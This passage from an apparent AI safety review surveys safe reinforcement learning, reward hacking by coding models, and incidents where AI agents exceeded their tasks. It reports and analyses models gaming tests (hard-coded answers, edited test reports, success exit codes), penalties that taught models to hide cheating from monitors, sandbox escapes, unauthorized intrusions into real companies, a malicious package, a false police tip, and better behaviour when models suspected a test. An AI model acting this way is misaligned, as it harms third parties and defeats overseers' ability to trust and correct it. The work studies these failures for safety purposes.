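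SOOPER also needs someone to return the robot to a starting position after each episode. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets as an open problem. Resetting a toy car takes a moment, but nobody can reset a power grid or a real email account from which a language-model agent has sent the wrong message.

### When the environment changes

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) surveys safe reinforcement learning in environments that change. Most work in the field assumes the environment stays the same. A 40 mph speed limit may be right for the roads where a car was tested, but it is too high off-road and may be dangerously low on a motorway. After such a change, the agent may have to learn both a new policy and a new definition of safety.

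The simplest response to a changing environment is to keep the agent in familiar conditions. This can preserve a strict safety guarantee as long as some part of the environment stays the same, but slow drift may eventually affect all of it. Other methods retrain the agent as new data arrive, try to infer the current conditions, or predict the next change.

Tomashevskiy finds that most of these methods assume a Lipschitz bound, which in practice means that conditions change slowly. The only two that give strict guarantees are Carr's shield and a 2025 method by Zhenyuan Yuan and colleagues that blocks actions leading towards unsafe states. Both need a description of the dangers in advance, and Yuan's method needs a new one for each task. The remaining methods allow some violations, or limit them only on average or with a certain probability. A strict guarantee needs a list of safe states that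 stays valid for the life of the agent, but in a changing environment the safe states can change.

The speed of adjustment also matters, because a car that adapts too slowly to ice may crash before it has adjusted. In January 2026, Tomashevskiy knew of no work that treated this speed as a safety requirement. By May, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) had proposed a method that does, combining a limit on adaptation speed with safety rules that depend on the conditions the agent infers and predicts.

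A trusted policy may no longer be safe if the robot changes, for example by losing a leg. SOOPER's uncertainty falls as it collects data, so after many episodes with an undamaged robot, its networks' predictions could agree closely and all be wrong for the damaged one. The rule would then allow actions that it should stop, at least until SOOPER had collected enough new data.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested other learning methods under this kind of damage. A simulated HalfCheetah had to run without exceeding a speed limit, and every million steps it lost a leg or got one back. The paper also includes a similar test on a four-legged robot and a third test on a robot arm that had to do household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug.

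An agent in these tests has to adapt to each change without forgetting what it learned before, since earlier conditions return. Existing methods generally failed to keep the agent within the safety limits and preserve what it had learned at the same time. Coursey and colleagues tried penalizing changes to the network weights that had mattered most on earlier tasks, which helped only partly. Their tests were also easier than many real situations, because the limits applied only on average and the agent was told whenever the task changed, whereas a rover on Mars would have to detect that a wheel was wearing out.

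## Coding models that learned to cheat on their training tasks

The simulated robots in Safety Gym earned reward from a program that could measure exactly whether they had reached the goal. Language models that write code usually learn from a less reliable measure, the results of tests run on their solutions to programming problems. For work that can't be tested this way, such as a summary or an explanation, the reward comes from a second neural network, called a reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

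Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list, and the only test checks that it turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3]. A function that sorts correctly passes, but so does one that always returns [1, 2, 3], and both earn the same reward. On *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, some models hard-coded the expected answers. Another way to cheat is to alter the program that checks the answer. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues built a small test in which a model can either do this or solve the mathematical puzzle it was given.

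Many training programs have the model attempt each problem several times and compare the attempts. An attempt with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a hard problem fail honestly and earn 0, while one cheats and earns 1. The cheat's advantage is 3.9. If half of the attempts had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only 1. A rare cheat on a problem the model can't solve therefore gets an unusually strong push. This fits a result from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, who found that easier training problems led to less cheating.

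### Training as an attack on the scorer

Reward hacking is also a robustness problem because, as with the learned rewards in the first section, training seeks out the scorer's weak points. Write the score of a solution y as

r̂(y) = r(y) + e(y)

where r is its true quality and e is the scorer's error. Training looks for a policy with the highest average r̂ by trying many solutions and keeping what works, whether the gain comes from r or from e. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates imitation learning as less risky, because a model trained to copy demonstrations earns nothing by fooling a scorer.

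Even small experiments involve a large search. Each of Wong and colleagues' coding runs had 400 steps of 256 attempts, or 102,400 in total, about half as many as people made against Anthropic's final jailbreak filter.

### The point where more training makes things worse

An attack on an image has a perturbation budget. The nearest equivalent for training is a limit on how far the policy π may move from the starting policy π₀, which researchers measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

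D(π‖π₀) = average of ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the answers y that π writes

It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the model writes answers that the starting model would rarely have written.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes with this divergence. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion weights played the part of the people. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, from which smaller reward models learned. Gao and colleagues then trained a language model to maximize a smaller model's score and tracked what the gold model would have given it. The gold score rose at first, then fell while the smaller model's score went on rising. It followed the curve

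R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the divergence, log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

dR/dd = α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = e^(α/β − 1)

The second derivative, −β/d, is negative, so this is a maximum, where quality is βd*. Quality falls back to its starting value when log d = α/β, at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5 and returns to zero when d is 12.2.

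Larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α. The peak depends exponentially on the ratio of α to β, so lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak out to d = 10.3 and raises it to 3.09. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps.

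*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data. In their mathematical model, it grows roughly as

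√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the divergence budget. Once data are the bottleneck, doubling the gain means raising M to its fourth power, so someone with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. The formula also suggests letting K grow with log M, since a larger budget mostly gives training more room to exploit errors. It fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well.

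Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately and that the curve might not hold for stronger ones. Cheating on code already fits the curve poorly, because a program that replaces the tests earns full marks without doing any of the task, so there may be no gradual decline to warn anyone.

### Anthropic's study and two attempts to repeat it

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They used coding environments from Anthropic's own training, where the model could cheat by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, quitting early with the exit code that signals success, or adding a file that changes the test report to "passed".

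Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover such cheats on its own, so the researchers either described the cheats in the prompt or first trained the model on invented documents about them. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) summarizes the outcome as strong, consistent misalignment on every test, including sabotage, cooperation with malicious people and pretending to be aligned. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when bad behaviour spreads to unrelated tasks in this way. Training on the documents alone had not produced it. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting, which changes how the training prompt describes the cheating.

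Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights or Anthropic's training environments, so a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models and public programming problems (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They again taught the models about the cheats in two ways. In one version, a prompt described the cheats and asked the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat in most settings. In the other, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented news articles, papers and blog posts, and only the two Olmo models learned to cheat.

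The table shows how often some of the cheating models gave misaligned answers. The prompted runs are among the most misaligned of their kind.

| Model and source of its knowledge | Open-ended questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
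| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the misbehaviour comes from two tests, and the rates vary widely between runs. Cheating may not explain all of it. The documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, contrary to Anthropic's finding. Olmo 7B also became slightly more misaligned when trained on the same problems with the cheats disabled.

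Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of coding environments with loopholes, and both models found ways to cheat without any hints. For example, when asked to write a compression program, a model might save the data uncompressed in a file, return a short string as the "compressed" version, and read the file back later. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but they scored close to zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, as they had before training. The exception was some failures by Kimi on one test, which the untrained version also failed.

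Both can become misaligned by other means, as they did after ordinary training on examples of insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that invented documents may teach a model to treat all cheating as one trait of a malicious character, while models that find cheats by themselves only learn useful tricks. They also admit that their training may have been too weak. Together, the three studies show that cheating can lead to wider misbehaviour but doesn't always, and nobody yet knows which part of the training determines whether it does.

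### Harm in pursuit of a score

In summer 2026, after Claude models had acted on real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic ran a larger experiment. It trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were open to cheating. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

In simulated security exercises, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organizations' infrastructure to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The version of the model before this training never carried out an unauthorized attack. But Hacker-Opus seemed aligned wherever there was no clear grader or no way to score by misbehaving, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve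 itself or sabotage research. Ordinary alignment tests would therefore have had trouble detecting the problem.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that another language model simulated every result of Hacker-Opus's actions in these tests. The experiment therefore shows that heavy training on faulty environments can make a model more likely to do simulated harm to finish a task. The comparison with the earlier version doesn't by itself separate the effect of cheating from that of more reinforcement learning. Cheating in training may also have contributed to the real incidents, which Qi and colleagues call a "tentative conclusion". In those incidents, models explained away evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic later found no single root cause for this biased reasoning, and found that it had not become more common over the course of training.

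*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives some independent support to the idea that training can make a model sensitive to its grader. The study used two copies of each model. One copy read documents in which graders reward a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite, and the other read documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy writes in the style its grader favours, the model is following the grader over the user. The gap between the copies grew during a training run of OpenAI's o3. For one coding style, it was 86 points in a cheating version of GPT-OSS 120B, compared with 33 in the original model.

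### Better scorers

A better scorer is the only remedy that removes the reward for cheating. Developers can keep some tests hidden from the model, check whether it has edited the test files, and have a person or another model read the solutions. If the scorer is a reward model, they can also collect new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues estimate that doing this in k rounds adds βd·log k to the final quality, if α and β stay the same across rounds.

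In spring 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for faults such as loopholes and broken tasks. Its human reviewers had dismissed some of the flagged environments as false alarms. In February, the company had discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after the model began leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty.

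Even if developers fix the loopholes they know about, a model may find others during training. Yudelson and Ivanov designed one environment so that no single cheat would work on all its tasks. GPT-OSS found one anyway by replacing a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success.

### Penalties for detected cheating

A monitor can flag suspicious solutions so that training penalizes them. Wong and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-4B, a small model that could overwrite the function that tested its code. One monitor was a larger language model, and another was a probe on Qwen's internal activations. With a simple penalty based on either monitor, the model still ended up cheating in most runs.

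The main problem was that the monitors made consistent mistakes, which training exploited, rather than that they were inaccurate. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose mistakes were random and so had no pattern to exploit. Simulated monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time did as well as the real ones or better, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training. With the 90% monitor, cheating received an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. With the real monitors, the solutions came to include text that made cheating look innocent, and the model's internal activations shifted so that the probe no longer detected it.

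Penalizing cheating can therefore make it harder to detect. A better probe, trained on examples from earlier runs, stopped the cheating, but in new runs the activations still drifted away from what the probe could detect. Penalizing only the final answer doesn't fully protect the model's written reasoning either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model trained to produce safe-looking answers may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Højmark and colleagues add that a penalty may change only what a model expects its grader to reward, in which case the model could still cheat where it expects no penalty.

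### Limits on drift

Many training programs subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which keeps the model close to its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping training early and gave no better quality at a given distance from the starting point.

A limit on drift also applies to cheating and real improvement alike. Suppose the starting model cheats on a problem in one attempt out of 100 and solves it honestly in one out of 10,000. Making it always cheat requires a divergence of at least log 100, or about 4.6, while making it always solve the problem honestly requires at least log 10,000, or about 9.2. A limit of 5 would allow constant cheating but not reliable honest work. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports experiments in which a stronger KL penalty suppressed cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained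 model's, so the penalty had also prevented most of the useful learning.

Golechha and colleagues found that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. This would make the cheating harder to catch by monitoring that reasoning. The finding comes from a few runs on open models.

### Describing the cheating differently

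Inoculation prompting leaves the loophole open and adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for or permits the cheating. Developers remove the instruction before release. They hope that the model learns to cheat only when asked, and that obeying an instruction to cheat doesn't teach it to behave badly in general. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), Anthropic used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

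The evidence outside Anthropic is mixed. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* reports a cheating rate of 23.3% at best, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without any remedy and tested under its training prompt. The results varied a lot between runs. In Golechha and colleagues' trial, the model learned to cheat sooner when it had permission, and two misalignment tests gave their worst results under inoculation prompts. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the opposite, telling a model that cheating was evil while still rewarding it for cheating. This caused no misalignment, though it should have if disobedience were what spreads misalignment.

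Inoculation also leaves the behaviour in the model, and a user may be able to trigger it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models that behaved well by default after training on insecure code, but became misaligned again when given a prompt such as "You are evil". Even prompts that only mentioned writing code brought the misalignment back to some extent.

Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with a new token that users can't type, then removed the token before release. In a test with examples of reward hacking, a Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time when prompted with an English description of the behaviour, compared with 14.7% after a form of inoculation that used English. However, the model had learned from written examples rather than by reinforcement learning. The method also didn't remove the behaviour. In a separate test on reckless advice about extreme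 sports, attackers with access to the weights found prompts that partly restored the reckless advice in two of the three models.

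## ROME and Claude: agents that acted outside their assigned task

Hacker-Opus did its damage inside a simulation, but the language-model agents in the cases below went beyond their tasks on real computers and networks. The cases came to light between December 2025 and October 2026, and there is no sign that an attacker was steering the agents.

### ROME's training run

ROME is a language model that research teams at Alibaba trained to write software and carry out other long tasks. It has 30 billion weights, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes what happened during its reinforcement learning.

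Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from ROME's training servers, including attempts to reach other machines on the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a break-in or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. According to the logs, ROME had started the steps that led to the traffic.

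ROME opened a tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address. Firewalls mainly filter incoming connections, so an outgoing one can give an outsider a way in. ROME also mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training. The task prompts contained no request for tunnels or mining, and the tasks did not require them.

An intruder is an unlikely explanation, because an intruder's traffic would not keep coinciding with particular episodes or appear in the logs as ROME's own tool calls. Misconfiguration may have contributed, since the network let a training agent connect to an outside address, but the agent still had to make the connection. It is harder to rule out that ROME ran a hidden miner accidentally, because many of its training tasks came from public code repositories, and public code sometimes contains hidden miners. Running such code would set off the same alerts at the same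 times. The paper's statement that ROME acted "proactively" counts against this explanation, but its account of the incident includes no commands or log entries that others could check.

The paper calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, which suggests that it helped ROME earn reward, but there is little evidence for that. A trick that earned reward should have become more common, but the team saw no clear pattern over time. A simpler explanation is that an agent trying a huge number of command sequences will sometimes try a harmful one.

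Anthropic has seen related behaviour in training. *Section 4a*, part of an outside summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The model used the internet to find shortcuts for its tasks, so in its case the reward may well have encouraged the behaviour.

The ROME team responded by collecting training scenarios about security, staying within set limits and honest reporting, and by planting hazards in otherwise ordinary tasks. In one example, the quickest way to finish a code-editing task is to change protected system files. The team then produced model runs that complete such tasks safely, for use in later training. Unlike the safe exploration methods for robots, this training data does nothing to stop an agent from trying a new kind of harmful action.

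### Four incidents in Claude's security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own security test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations.

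The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources. Claude's review of the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access found no other cases of similar severity.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude's task in each exercise was to break into a practice machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

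| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Planned to publish a malicious software package that the practice target would install | Published it on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used one security company's leaked credentials to enter a database |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Could not find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account |
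| Internal research model | Lost its practice target when the machine shut down on schedule | Broke into one unrelated company's systems, then stopped after recognizing that the company was real |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Cut off its own target by accident, then tried to quit, but the command to quit did not work | Entered another organization's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information |

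Early on, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it spent hundreds of steps looking for a phone number to register one, at one point trying to find money to pay for the number. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them, so the harm could easily have been worse.

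### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents more to the faulty setup than to the models. The models had been told they had no internet access, so it seemed reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic revised this view and blamed biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep going when this could cause harm.

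The best evidence comes from experiments on the original transcripts. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions came with a clear statement that the systems were real.

To test whether Mythos 5 carried out the attack only because it mistakenly believed the internet wasn't real, the researchers went back to the point where it was about to commit to its plan, added evidence that the internet was real, and let it continue. The model then said the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, the same as before. When they added a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by the original route,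 though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but its effect weakened over time. It stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, and in 40% after the model had taken three more turns.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by identifying the company as real but treating an attack on it as permitted. When given further evidence that the company was real, it kept interacting with the company's systems in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without that evidence. A notice that access was forbidden lowered the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read data. An instruction from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

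Anthropic had been somewhat optimistic in July because the newest of the three models, the internal research model, had decided to stop. But when researchers restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. It stopped every time when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never stopped when they inserted one that the internet was simulated. The model also seemed willing to give up, since it always took an approved way to quit within four turns of losing its practice target when the instructions offered one.

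These experiments have weaknesses. A language model simulated the results of the models' actions in the longer reruns, and language models graded much of the output. The company was also studying its own products, although it has given METR, an independent evaluation organization, wide access for a separate investigation.

### A British test and a false police tip

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, so a faulty connection cannot explain the incident there. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

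Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases, some on US government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact.

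Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it used the police tip form to say that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

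### What kind of failure each one was

| Event | Closest category | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ROME's mining and tunnel | Unsafe exploration | It happened during training, the tasks did not need it, and there is no sign that it earned reward |
| Opus 4.7's attack on a company | Mistaken belief about permission | Notices about permission changed its behaviour, while evidence that the company was real did not |
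| Research model's break-in | Mistaken belief about the setting | It always stopped when its reasoning said that the situation was real |
| Early Opus 4.6's break-in | Mistaken belief about the setting | 87% of its reasoning steps treated the targets as part of the exercise, and it tried repeatedly to quit |
| Mythos 5's package | Side effect, with a mistaken belief as a partial cause | Evidence that the internet was real changed what it said but not what it did |
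| Mythos 5 in the British test | Side effect, provisionally | Internet access was intentional, and the harm lay outside the exercise |
| False police tip | Side effect | The instructions left out forms, and misleading the police served no purpose in the task |
| Getting around fees and tool limits | Close to reward hacking | Claude got results by routes that the restrictions were meant to close |

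Mythos 5 described the harm in its reasoning before it went ahead with the package, so calling the package a side effect understates what went wrong. The companies that ran it were not the target, just as a vase is not the target of a cleaning robot that breaks it, but the robot may have no information about vases.

The false tip is a closer match. Someone wrote a sensible list of forbidden actions but left one out, and impact penalties are meant to cover such gaps.

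Reward hacking may be one of the causes of the Claude cases, although none of them is reward hacking in the strict sense, because a test has no training reward to exploit. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, Hacker-Opus carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

### Measuring destructive acts

Anthropic has since built tests that recreate the conditions of the incidents. The first is a simulated security exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted scope. A run counts as severely harmful if the model fakes an identity, plants malicious software, deceives a person or breaks into an outside system. The second uses coding tasks that a model can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it is supposed to work in.

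| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The security exercise figures come from 150 runs, so the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is only about three runs, too few to be meaningful. The gap between those two models and Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Anthropic's own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to do so more often. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in the coding tasks but did something severely harmful in a third of the security exercises, so a good result on one test does not reliably predict a good result on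 the other.

The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real users give an agent an impossible task with unclear limits.

A third test measures biased reasoning in twelve simulated scenarios, such as one that tempts a model to publish a malicious package. Another model scores the reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6.

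Results also depend on where a test starts. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same outside summary as the figures on Mythos Preview's training, reports a 0.8% failure rate for that model on one test. But in coding tests that started partway through a prepared transcript, the model acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. This fits the finding that Mythos 5 was harder to stop once it was a few turns into a course of action.

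Developers also monitor their agents in use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 exceeded its bounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, always to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. That rate could still mean almost 100 cases per million completions, and it includes only the cases the monitors catch.

Monitors can make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to the same conclusion, that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

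Anthropic now asks testers to use several layers of protection, including isolated environments, checks that a task can be solved, and live monitors that can end a run. It also recommends writing limits as instructions, such as telling a model not to use the internet, because an instruction still applies if the setup is faulty. A model that is told it has no internet access, but then finds that it does, may conclude that the internet it found is fake.

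### Models that suspect a test

In the simulated exercises, a model is correct if it concludes that its environment is fake. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 caused severe harm, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people and companies as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm only when they had said the environment was a simulation. Their rates of about 30% may therefore reflect a willingness to do harm, or just a correct guess that nobody could get hurt.

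A model that suspects it is being tested can also look safer than it is. Upstox reports that Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected that it was being watched, an effect that Anthropic called "moderate". Testers can't correct for suspicion by adjusting every score in the same direction, because a model may behave well if it thinks someone is testing its character but attack more readily if it thinks it is in a hacking exercise. Suspicion also complicates comparisons between models. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, which explains part of their lower rates of harm, but they also did less harm when they reached that conclusion.

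Training may encourage models to excuse harmful acts as simulated, because many training environments are simulations. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that a website or application was fake. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was in a sandbox, but a model that has learned to treat harm as acceptable in simulations could do real damage if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one even once.

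### Whether safety training lasts

Part of Mythos 5's record stems from a choice Anthropic made between safety and convenience after training two versions of the model. The first version practised on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where it earned reward only for accepting failure. The second skipped those tasks and was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake.

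A later experiment supports that judgement. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider range of safety tasks. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

Developers often train a model further after its safety training, which could undo the benefit. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested this on four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The models worked on 144 tasks with simulated tools, most of them legitimate requests that carried some risk. In one task, the user asks the agent to free as much disk space as possible, and the agent has to work out that it shouldn't delete important files. Other language models scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

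Plaut expected the models to start out safe and lose that safety with helpfulness training. Instead, they scored poorly on safety from the start, because they tended to act at the first opportunity without looking for more information. Plaut therefore trained them for safety, using pairs of runs in which one was safer than the other, and then for helpfulness in the same way. The share of the safety gain that survived was

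(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

Averaged over the experiments, models kept 84% of the gain from safety training after both stages. For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a score of 1.0 and safety training alone gave 2.0, a model that kept 84% of the gain would score 1.84.

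Earlier studies of chatbots had found that a small amount of further training could undo a model's refusals. Plaut's result doesn't contradict them, because refusing a harmful request is a different skill from carrying out a legitimate one carefully. The training method may also have contributed, because it limits how far the model drifts from its starting point, which in the second stage was the model that had already learned to be safe. Plaut chose this method to match the usual setup in earlier studies, but helpfulness training without such a limit might erase more of what the model had learned about safety.

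The persistence came with a loss of helpfulness. Across all training methods, the models that gained more safety lost more helpfulness (R² = 0.77), and training for both at once produced a result on the same trend line. Yet the training data included runs that did well on both. An agent could usually get a perfect safety score and a high helpfulness score by looking up the relevant information and then offering the user clear options without acting on any of them. None of the four models learned to do this consistently.
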